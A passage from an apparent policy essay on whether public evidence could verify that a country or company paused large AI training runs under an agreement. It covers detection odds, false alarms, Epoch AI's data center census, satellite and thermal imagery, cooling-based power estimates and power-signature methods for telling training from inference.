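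Little good data exists on how often outsiders find things that somebody has hidden. One comparison is AI chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents sent to China illegally, against a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total.

A violator can also react to the search itself. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a mathematical model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect, and the other side can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two months and chooses the month by tossing a coin. A violator can wait until the second month and cheat only if the inspection has already happened, since otherwise it is certain to come that month. The inspector then never catches a violation, even though half of all months are inspected.

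A training run lasts too long to be timed around observations, but a violator can also choose where to run it. An open-source analyst who publishes the list of sites under observation tells a violator which sites to avoid. Keeping the list secret would make the work harder for others to check, and that openness to checking is its main advantage over secret intelligence. Publishing the details only after the monitoring period ends would help, although a violator could still use them to avoid detection under the next agreement.

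A cautious analyst can calculate d, the probability of detection, for the violator's best strategy instead of an average one. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) does this for a proposed method to verify that a country has not diverted nuclear material from its submarines. It models inspection as a game between the inspector and the host country, and looks for a detection probability that the inspector can count on whatever the host does. This standard may be too strict to be useful to an analyst with only public evidence, because the violator's best strategy may be to use a busy, lawful data center. If d is close to zero there, finding nothing hardly changes the odds that a run took place.

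But violators may make mistakes. Hiding a site takes money and time, and more people have to keep the secret. *How to Catch a GPU* describes even a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal. A violator also can't be sure what the other side's spies know. And a good search may prevent the violation. In one version of the model in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector who commits in advance to the right random plan can get the inspected party to obey for as long as inspections remain. Such a search lowers p as well as raising d.

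### False alarms and what they cost

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the two errors an inspection can make: a false alarm, when the other side has obeyed the rules, and a non-detection, when it has broken them. Reducing one usually increases the other. An analyst who accused everyone, for example, would detect every violation but also accuse everyone who had complied. In the submarine proposal, the inspector must keep false alarms below 5 percent. The host can therefore choose an arrangement that forces the inspector to set a high threshold for raising an alarm, which lowers the chance of detecting a real diversion.

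False alarms are a bigger problem when there are many places to look and few violators. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether US electricity data could reveal hidden clusters as small as 16 H100s. A violator might link hundreds of these clusters for one run. Each draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households, but about 943,000 US commercial buildings, 16 percent of the total, also average more than 25 kilowatts.

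Most of those buildings use much less electricity at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. So Parshall also calculated how flat each building's demand is by dividing its average load by its peak. Among buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 in a measured sample had a typical monthly ratio above 0.9, compared with about 7.5 of 492,000 in a model of the national building stock. Applied to all 492,000 buildings, the measured rate would produce about 3,700 false alarms, though the true number could be well below that because the measured buildings are a convenience sample. If ten of the buildings held clusters, an inspector would have to find them among several thousand candidates at the measured rate, but among fewer than twenty at the model's rate.

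Neither test directly detects a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios a government would need on the order of 30,000 inspections a year to find such clusters, about as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out. That is feasible for a government but not for the journalist's analyst.

The naval reactor proposal treats a false alarm as much less serious than a missed diversion. That makes sense for an inspector who can quietly take a second measurement. For an open-source analyst, an alarm may be a public accusation against a company or a country. A false one could ruin the analyst's reputation or give a government an excuse to leave the agreement. The analyst therefore has good reason to publish only strong cases, but this lowers d. The search would miss a real run that left only a suspicious power contract and an odd job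 posting if the analyst set both aside as too weak.

The basic rule assumes that a search never raises an alarm when there was no run. If it does so with probability a, finding nothing multiplies the odds of a run by (1 − d)/(1 − a) instead of 1 − d. With the 10 percent prior and d at 46 percent, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent raises the final probability of a run only from 5.7 percent to 5.9, but a rate of 30 percent raises it to 7.9. An empty result is weaker evidence against a run when false alarms are common, because it then depends partly on the search happening not to raise one.

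### Are these numbers just invented?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p or d. An analyst can't calculate how often countries cheat on agreements to limit AI training, because there has never been a series of such agreements to count from. An analyst who writes "10 percent" may just be putting a number on a hunch.

Stone and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Nobody could repeat the Air France crash 1,000 times and record where the plane came down, so they used subjective probabilities based on their best understanding of the evidence. They acknowledged that some of these were guesses. Aircraft had searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as planned, so the team assumed a 70 percent chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. They also capped their estimates of sensor performance at 90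 percent, because manufacturers' and operators' figures had tended to be too optimistic in past searches.

The search for the plane succeeded, but the analogy is imperfect. The plane was certainly somewhere on the ocean floor, and finding it showed that the method had identified the right place. In the journalist's case there may be nothing to find, so nobody may ever notice if the analyst's numbers are bad.

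I think the better defense of making explicit guesses is that people otherwise make them implicitly. Anyone who finds an empty search reassuring has already assumed that it would probably have found evidence of a training run if one had taken place.

 Writing the assumption down lets a critic attack it.

The analyst can also give ranges. With a prior of 5 to 20 percent and a detection probability of 30 to 70 percent, the chance that a run took place after an empty search is between about 2 and 15 percent. Even this wide range is incompatible with both "the country certainly complied" and "it probably cheated". Alternatively, the analyst can start from the conclusion a reader wants to reach and work out how good the search would have to be. A reader who starts at 10 percent and wants to end below 5 percent only has to decide whether the search would have caught more than about half of all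 violations, which is easier to argue about than an exact figure.

Even very uncertain estimates can settle some questions. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a July 2026 post about a proposed US-China deal to slow AI, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges that many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects. The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, a fourteenfold range. But its median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about ninety times what a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP requires. Even if that median were ten times too high, the project would still have more than enough chips for the run.

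## Finding the data centers

The probability of detecting a run depends first on whether the analyst would have found the building where it took place. No public list covers every data center. The most useful free substitute is probably Epoch AI's census, which in late November 2026 listed 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together (usually within 10 kilometers), share an operator or a chip owner, and run chips specialized for AI.

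### From a tip to an address

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group usually first learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, other people's databases, social media or its own older list of computing clusters. It then turns to satellite images and permits.

Sometimes researchers know only which county a data center is in. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and the researchers knew that some were in Madison County. They looked over images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the next one easier to recognize. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's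 Prometheus data center.

If the images don't show where a data center is, a document often does. Most data centers in the United States need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and many local governments put these permits online. A permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Backup generators can often power an entire site, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly cover much less of the load. An analyst who relies only on the permit could therefore underestimate the site's power demand.

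Companies themselves disclose a good deal about their data centers. Crusoe, which is developing OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report. Elon Musk has posted about xAI's data centers several times.

These methods work well when a data center's owner doesn't mind attention. A violator would not publish an impact report, so the analyst would lack the tip that starts most searches.

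### Three signs and the images that show them

From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI tells them apart by three kinds of equipment that appear together. The most useful sign is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, which stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators look like plain boxes in a row beside the building. The third sign is a substation, which receives power from the grid and changes its voltage. In the United States, it is usually an open gray lot full of metal equipment and cables, but in China a building often covers it.

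What an analyst can see in a satellite image depends on its resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images at 10-meter resolution. These show cleared land and new roofs, but a large cooling fan 5.5 meters across is only about half a pixel wide.

The analyst needs commercial satellite images to see the equipment itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, gives 50 centimeters as the minimum resolution for seeing the main features. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers, which cool with outside air instead of evaporating water, generally requires a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

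Detailed satellite images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, covering a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. Data centers tend to cluster near power infrastructure and fiber lines, so nobody would need to buy images of the whole country. But an analyst on an ordinary budget still has to use free images and tips to choose a few places, and buy detailed images only of those.

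### From fans to megawatts

A building's cooling equipment has to carry away the heat from its computers, so it gives a rough idea of how much power they can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It relates a unit's cooling capacity to its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst counts the units in the image and calculates:

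IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a correction for the heat that comes from power supplies and lighting instead of the computers.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts using standard industry conversions.

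The method isn't always this accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors Epoch AI has seen in practice are smaller. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips. However, the researchers had tuned the model on those same figures after larger initial errors, so it may be somewhat less accurate on new sites.

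Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch estimates a site's IT power at 100 megawatts, there is an 80 percent chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. If a similar mistake had turned 50 MW into 100 MW, the result might have looked plausible.

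Cross-checking sources helps when estimating a data center's power capacity. Epoch AI had six sources for Stargate Abilene, whose figures for total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

These errors often don't matter for the journalist's claim. A six-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs 13 to 24 megawatts of IT power, depending on the chips. A site that Epoch AI puts at 100 megawatts could have hosted it even if the true figure were half that. The errors matter more for a higher threshold, where a run might need most of a site's capacity and the analyst hopes to rule the site out as too small.

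### What images proved at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists study compared images with company statements at two sites. The first was a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the site's outline and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate.

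On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the metal framework appears to have neared completion only around August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had first promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it said that an initial phase would be completed in December 2026.

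These images were good enough to show that a company had apparently overstated its progress. But Khazna wanted people to know about its building, so we can't infer much from Ajman about how well images would work against a violator.

The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35, a number the company had not publicized. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

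The October count supports a narrow negative claim, that xAI had no more than 15 turbines on the site that day. The claim is convincing because the turbines stand outdoors in a small, known area and a single image covers all of it. It would be weaker if any of those conditions didn't hold. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2, its second data center nearby, across the state line in Mississippi. An analyst who counted only at the Memphis address would have missed them.

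The study concludes that optical images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. Even very large data centers may look too generic to identify, and the study describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. The classifier discussed in *How to Catch a GPU* recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test, but that is easier than searching a country full of warehouses and factories that could be mistaken for data centers. Baker and colleagues expect images and other open sources to help find hidden data centers, especially when inspectors can visit the suspect sites, which the journalist's analyst cannot arrange.

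The Federation of American Scientists reports that in late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing infrastructure, argued that satellite images can be of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. Even at known sites, they said, the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from an image. The Federation agrees that optical images can't show chips inside a building, but argues that they can still independently verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

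Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were somewhat too pessimistic about estimating power capacity, at least where the cooling equipment is visible. Their objection about chip type still stands, because Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time, which requires knowing who the owner is.

### What 46 percent coverage means

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the data centers it had located held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. It divides the capacity of those sites by an estimate of all the AI computing capacity in use, which it derives from chip sales. Both numbers are estimates, which helps explain the wide interval.

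The 46 percent figure is the share of capacity that the census covers, not the chance of finding a hidden data center. A few very large sites account for much of that share. The five with the most IT power, led by Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, make up 5 percent of the sites in the census but 26 percent of its power. The census would very probably include a new site as large as New Carlisle, but would probably miss a 15-megawatt one. A site is even less likely to be included if its owner is trying to conceal it.

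A data center's absence from Epoch AI's list does not mean that it is hidden. The group looks mainly for large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that were operating before 2024. 404 Media reported that coverage was only 15 percent in November 2025. By September 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent, across 86 sites. Coverage rose because Epoch AI expanded its search, not because owners became more open.

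Other researchers know of many more buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes databases, sold by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that track over 5,000 data centers outside China and more than 1,000 inside it. Many of these are not AI data centers, and someone can list a building without knowing which chips are in it. Still, much of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's census is probably in buildings that somebody has already mapped.

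For the journalist's claim, the important figure is the capacity that remains unlocated. If 15.1 GW is 46 percent of the total, about 18 GW is unlocated, with a range of 4 to 35 GW across Epoch AI's interval. These estimates assume that the unlocated chips provide as much computing per watt as the located ones. Even 4 GW is about 300 times the power needed for a six-month run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s.

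A worldwide census would need to cover about 99.96 percent of capacity to show that the unlocated remainder was too small for that run. For a run of 10^28 FLOP, which needs about 1.3 GW over six months, 96 percent would be enough. A census of two countries would have less to cover, and the required percentage would be lower, because the same run would be a larger share of a smaller total. It is hard to imagine a public census reaching 99.96 percent. Coverage of 96 percent is far off but conceivable, especially if the agreement covered a shorter period and the run therefore needed more power.

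### What the search misses

Epoch AI warns that its census may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a registry of every data center drawing more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, would have thousands to tens of thousands of entries. The paper considers rogue data centers difficult to detect and recommends tracking the chips instead.

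Data centers in existing buildings can also be hard to find. The search in Madison County began with a patch of cleared land, but a company that moves chips into an old factory or office building doesn't clear land or put up a new roof. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers in such buildings may lack the features that make large ones recognizable. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy rates in Chinese data centers, so there may be plenty of suitable space, and a new tenant there might change little that a satellite could see.

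Some designs have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard data center has no fans visible from above, but Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI servers pack more power into the same space. That would help an analyst looking for new buildings, but the existing ones will be around for years. Data centers also vary in structure, and part of Meta's Prometheus consists of weatherproof tents.

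Clouds can hide a site for weeks in rainy regions, but a data center takes many months to build and stays where it is, so a clear image will usually come along. Clouds are a bigger problem when the analyst needs to know whether a site was running in a particular month.

Missing permits are harder to make up for. Rules for publishing them vary between local governments in the United States and even more between countries. Without permits, the analyst loses a check on the cooling estimate and often the name of the owner.

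Images and press reports are likely to miss the same data centers. A small data center in an existing building is hard to recognize in images, and it is also likely to have fewer employees and attract less local news than a large one.

### What Horinger shows about searching in China

Data centers are hard to find in China. Everlyn and colleagues say published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Most primary sources are in Chinese, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and the biggest tenant, ByteDance, is private. Even so, public evidence can show quite a lot about a large site once someone has found it.

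*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the West and South zones, two finished buildings each have dense rows of cooling equipment. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers, and their number did not change for at least six months. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per unit of space as average servers, so Cottier and Bye conclude that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

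That negative finding about particular buildings is fairly persuasive. Amazon's design shows that a building can hold AI chips without visible fans. But Huawei put extra cooling on otherwise identical buildings at the same campus, which suggests that it needed such equipment there.

For the four other buildings, the cooling model gave 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI reduced this to about 216 megawatts because only some 76 percent of the server racks in the area were reportedly in use. Three of the four buildings, which account for 170 megawatts, showed signs of operation, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored ghost images of moving fans. Heat images can give similar clues. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye calculate that the three buildings hold chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

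Heim and Pilz's objection about chip types matters here. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia B200s instead of Huawei's Ascend chips, the computing capacity would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate, and the cooling towers would look the same. There is no sign of B200s at Horinger, but an analyst who suspected chip smuggling could not rule them out from images alone.

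Epoch AI also searched China's main data center hubs for rivals to Horinger, studied several of the leading candidates closely, and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one of them has 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance. Uncertainty about who owns the chips would undermine a claim about ByteDance, but not one about what happened on Chinese territory.

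The search was reassuring about very large sites in the usual hubs, but it was not designed to find a 20-megawatt site or one far from those hubs.

### How late the public finds out

An image of the Ajman site from May 3, 2024, shows two fenced construction yards with vehicles and building materials. Khazna announced the project more than five months later. Anyone could have obtained the image, but nothing in it identified the project as a data center. The Federation of American Scientists could interpret the yards because Khazna had since explained what they were for.

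Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline of the Chinese campus. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, so Huawei did not keep the project secret. The first AI building was running by June 11, 2025, with an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published its report almost 17 months later, on November 6, 2026.

In those 17 months, Huawei could have completed about three six-month runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another, in the first building alone. No agreement forbade that, and nothing suggests that Huawei did so. But if an agreement had been in force, it could have expired before outsiders had a careful public estimate of the building's capacity.

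The dates are approximate. The building was structurally complete in an image from February 24, 2025, and operating in one from June 11, so it could have started operating at almost any time in between. The published history then has no entry until March 5, 2026. That gap of nearly nine months is longer than the period of the journalist's agreement.

Construction may also be getting too fast for this method. Everlyn and colleagues say that China routinely delivers 100-megawatt data centers in under 12 months. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to operation, which gives local reporters and satellite analysts more time to notice a project.

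Discovering a data center late is less of a problem for judging whether a past run took place than for giving early warning. Image archives keep growing, and older images are easier to obtain than new ones, so an analyst who hears of a site in 2028 can check whether it existed in 2026. A journalist who asks two years after the six months end will therefore get a stronger answer than one who asks the next day, but by then the model from a forbidden run could have been in use for most of those two years.

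## Telling what a known data center was used for

Once the analyst has found a data center large enough for the run, they need to work out what it computed during the six months, which is what the journalist is asking. Images of the cooling equipment give a fair estimate of how much computing the site could do. Most other public evidence concerns whether its computers were running, and a busy data center looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

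A good test case is a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, which would draw 57 MW, including cooling. Parshall puts the average American household's demand at 1.2 kilowatts, so the run would use as much power as about 47,500 homes.

### Heat, exhaust and electricity figures

Ordinary satellite photographs show little about how a data center is operating. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the outside of a finished data center changes little, and that cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there.

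Heat is a better sign. SatVu sells thermal satellite images, and its second satellite, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), one image covers 16 square kilometers and can show which cooling units and substations are active, often days or weeks before the owner announces that a site has opened. This is a sales pitch to investors, but the basic claim is plausible, because a building that starts giving off 57 MW of heat should look different from an empty one.

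SatVu illustrates the method with a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows which equipment is under load, but an analyst could not tell from heat alone whether the machines inside were mining bitcoin or training a model.

A satellite in low orbit can image a site only when it passes over, and clouds block thermal infrared, although SatVu describes its monitoring as continuous. An analyst needs more frequent images of a site that could finish a run quickly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. If each chip is about as fast as a B200, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in two weeks at 40 percent utilization. One image a month showing the building cold would not rule out a run there. Cold images every few days would be fairly convincing,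 but they will be rare once a site is operating, because AI chips are so expensive that few owners leave them idle for months. Thermal images are therefore mainly useful for ruling out buildings that had not yet opened.

Planes and drones can photograph a site in much finer detail, and with a thermal camera they can show which generators are hot. The photographs of xAI's 35 turbines in Memphis came from a chartered plane. But each flight covers only a few minutes and requires someone nearby and the government's permission, so an analyst is unlikely to get such pictures of a sensitive site in a rival country.

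Data centers that generate their own power leave other records. Parshall notes that US power plants report their generation monthly, and that their output also appears in emissions reports. A 57 MW load uses about 41,000 megawatt-hours in a month, which would be obvious if the generators supplied nothing else. Usually the generators' output matches the data center's load less closely. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI's Colossus draws on the grid when demand is low and uses its own generators at peak times. The turbines' exhaust would then follow the local grid's busy hours more than the computers' activity.

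Utilities occasionally publish figures for a single customer. In May 2025, Memphis's utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus and had asked for another 150 MW. The site therefore had more than enough power for a 57 MW run, but the figures don't show its month-to-month consumption, which an analyst would need to spot a change.

| Evidence | Detail in space | Detail in time | Who can get it | What it would show of a 57 MW load |
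|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellite images | 3.5 m | Snapshots in clear weather | Anyone who can pay | Clear heat at an otherwise idle site, little at a busy one |
| Photographs from planes or drones | Centimeters | A few minutes per flight | People nearby, where the law allows flights | Which generators and cooling units are hot |
| Generation and emissions reports | One power plant | Monthly in the US | Anyone, where governments publish them | About 41,000 MWh a month, mixed with the site's other loads |
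| Utility announcements | One site or substation | Occasional | Anyone, if the utility publishes them | That the site had enough power for the run |
| Regional and national statistics | A region or country | Hourly to yearly | Anyone | Nothing recognizable |
| A utility's own sensors | One grid connection | Up to 30 or more readings a second | The utility | The size of the load and possibly its rhythm |

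Regional and national electricity statistics are easy to get, but a 57 MW load is too small to detect in them. Ardestani and colleagues give US generating capacity in 2024 as 1,230 GW. Even if only a third of that was running at once, the training run would account for about one part in 7,000 of the power generated. Statistics about data centers alone are not much more useful. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) puts their worldwide consumption in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, and 90 days at 57 MW would use 0.12 terawatt-hours, or 0.03 percent of that.

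Regional demand also moves by far more than 57 MW for ordinary reasons. On July 22, 2026, after a single fault on a power line, data centers drawing about 3,800 MW switched to backup power in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. That is 67 times the load of the run. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, add that even sensor readings from a data center's own grid connection can't always show why the load changed, because a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical. A fall in load at one of OpenAI's data centers on the day the company paused training would therefore have been consistent with its statement but would not have confirmed it.

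### Why a busy site could be doing either job

According to Ardestani and colleagues, Meta's engineers had to size their cluster's power supply for the first stage of training, the most demanding job the cluster might run. A data center built this way has the substation and cooling for a large training run even if it is only ever used to answer customers' requests.

The clearest difference an outsider might see between training and inference is how their power use changes over a day. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training, viewed hour by hour, to a large and fairly steady industrial load, while inference follows its users' daily and weekly habits. An analyst might therefore suspect training if thermal images show a site equally hot at 3 p.m. and 3 a.m.

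Steady activity through the day and night would be weak evidence that a data center was doing a training run forbidden by an agreement. The owner might be serving customers in several time zones, or filling the quiet hours with work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents. The site might also be doing training that the agreement allows. A daily pattern doesn't exclude a forbidden run either, since inference on most of the chips could produce the pattern while a run continued on the rest.

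The run could be a small part of a large site's work. In Meta's cluster it would occupy about 13,000 of the 83,000 chips for 90 days, or about 6,400 for six months. To rule out the slower run by accounting for the site's computing, an analyst would have to show that other work used more than 92 percent of it for all six months. I don't know of any public source that comes close to showing this for a commercial data center.

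### The rhythm of training

Training and inference use power differently from second to second. During the first stage of training, all the chips calculate, stop to exchange results, and calculate again, roughly once a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when the chips pause. Because they pause together, the whole building's power demand swings. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not create similar patterns. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), which uses load traces from real data centers, says only that inference may involve fewer synchronized servers and so produce smaller fluctuations.

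The best public measurements come from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) studied a 100 MW AI training load using grid sensors that take 30 readings a second. The same group had earlier studied more than a year of data from the site. The load's main oscillation was slower than one cycle a second, and its character could change completely every few days as the operator changed the training setup. Cheerla and Yogarathnam put the oscillation at about 0.4 cycles a second and report that it first looked like a grid stability problem.

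To find the changes automatically, Mishra and colleagues split the record into one-minute windows, calculated how much power each contained at every frequency, and looked for moments when that mixture shifted. In a three-hour sample from July 2025, their program correctly marked the beginning and end of all five bursts of a faster fluctuation and raised no false alarms in between. So a utility can follow a training site's activity in some detail from its own side of the connection. However, Mishra and colleagues already knew that this was a training load. They did not test whether the program could identify a training load among unknown data centers, and the public doesn't have the data to try.

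*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether power readings could distinguish the two workloads. The program searches a five-minute power record for a rhythm of about one cycle per second and tracks it if it drifts, which happens when a slow chip delays the others. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs and gave a false alarm in 1 percent of records that contained no large training run. At that rate, checking a meter every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's records reduced this to 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

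Those results require a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Parshall reports that most commercial electricity meters in the United States record every 15 minutes or every hour. A 15-minute interval is 1,800 times too long, so even an analyst who obtained a data center's ordinary electricity records could not use this method.

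Finding the rhythm is also not enough to identify a forbidden run. Kimpson and colleagues note that some inference, such as working through a large batch of requests offline, may have a similar cycle. Smaller training runs that the agreement allows would have one too, and nobody can tell from the rhythm alone how many operations a run has performed. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have now supplied some, but nobody yet knows whether they hold outside a simulation.

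Measurements on real chips are more encouraging, but they require opening the server. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded 1,610 power traces from a probe on a single chip's power supply, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97 percent for a probe of this kind and 98.2 percent for a method that reads the chip's own sensors. Both methods are available to an inspector with access but not to someone outside the data center.

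The rhythm may also become fainter for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Large power swings can damage the grid, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, describes them as a growing problem for operators. EasyRider, a power supply for server racks, turns the swings into gradual changes in the power drawn from the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that one utility, Southern Company, limits a data center's fluctuations to 10 MW at the frequencies typical of training. If the computers in the 57 MW example drew 30 percent less during each pause, which Kimpson and colleagues give as a typical figure, the swing would be about 14 MW, and a law-abiding operator might have to smooth it. An analyst therefore can't treat a smooth load as a sign of guilt, or as a sign that no training took place.

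All of these methods need a fast meter at the site or on its grid connection. A utility may already have one on the connection and can read it without the data center's consent, so a government could probably learn a good deal by asking its own utilities. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, compared readings from its feeder lines and its customers' meters to find stolen electricity, much of it going to cannabis growers. The utility reduced annual theft by more than 80 percent. But BC Hydro owned the sensors and could trace the stolen power to particular places. The journalist's analyst has no such data, and a foreign utility would have little reason to share it.

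### When the user is a tenant

An analyst may know who owns a data center but not who uses it. One company may own the building, another may own the chips inside, and a third may rent those chips for a few months. The rental contract is usually private, and the tenant needs no building permit or grid connection of its own.

A claim about territory covers any run on a country's soil, whoever carried it out. An analyst still needs the tenants' names to check the journalist's claim, because the limit applies to the total of everything one developer did toward a single model. If the same developer rented part of five data centers, each part might be well below the limit and the total above it. With the names, the analyst also knows whose model releases, staff and public statements to check.

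A claim about one company's conduct is even harder to establish. Watching every building OpenAI is known to use would not confirm that it had paused training if it could rent chips elsewhere.

The companies that rent out chips know much more. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they collect data on how heavily customers use the chips and how much network traffic they generate, so they know who is renting a lot of computing power. That information would be very useful to a regulator. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that one provider may see only part of a run, and the whole would be hard to recognize without information from the others. They also find that rules requiring providers to identify their customers are developing too slowly to deal with this.

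### Runs spread over several sites

If one run can use several sites at once, the analyst can't rule out a run just by checking whether each site was large enough for it.

Developers can divide the data for each training step among several data centers that each hold a copy of the model. Each site calculates a change to the weights from its share of the data, the sites exchange and combine their results, and all of them begin the next step with the same new weights. But chips sit idle if the exchange takes too long.

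Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 each across more than one data center, though the distances between the centers are not public. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested a similar method between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart.

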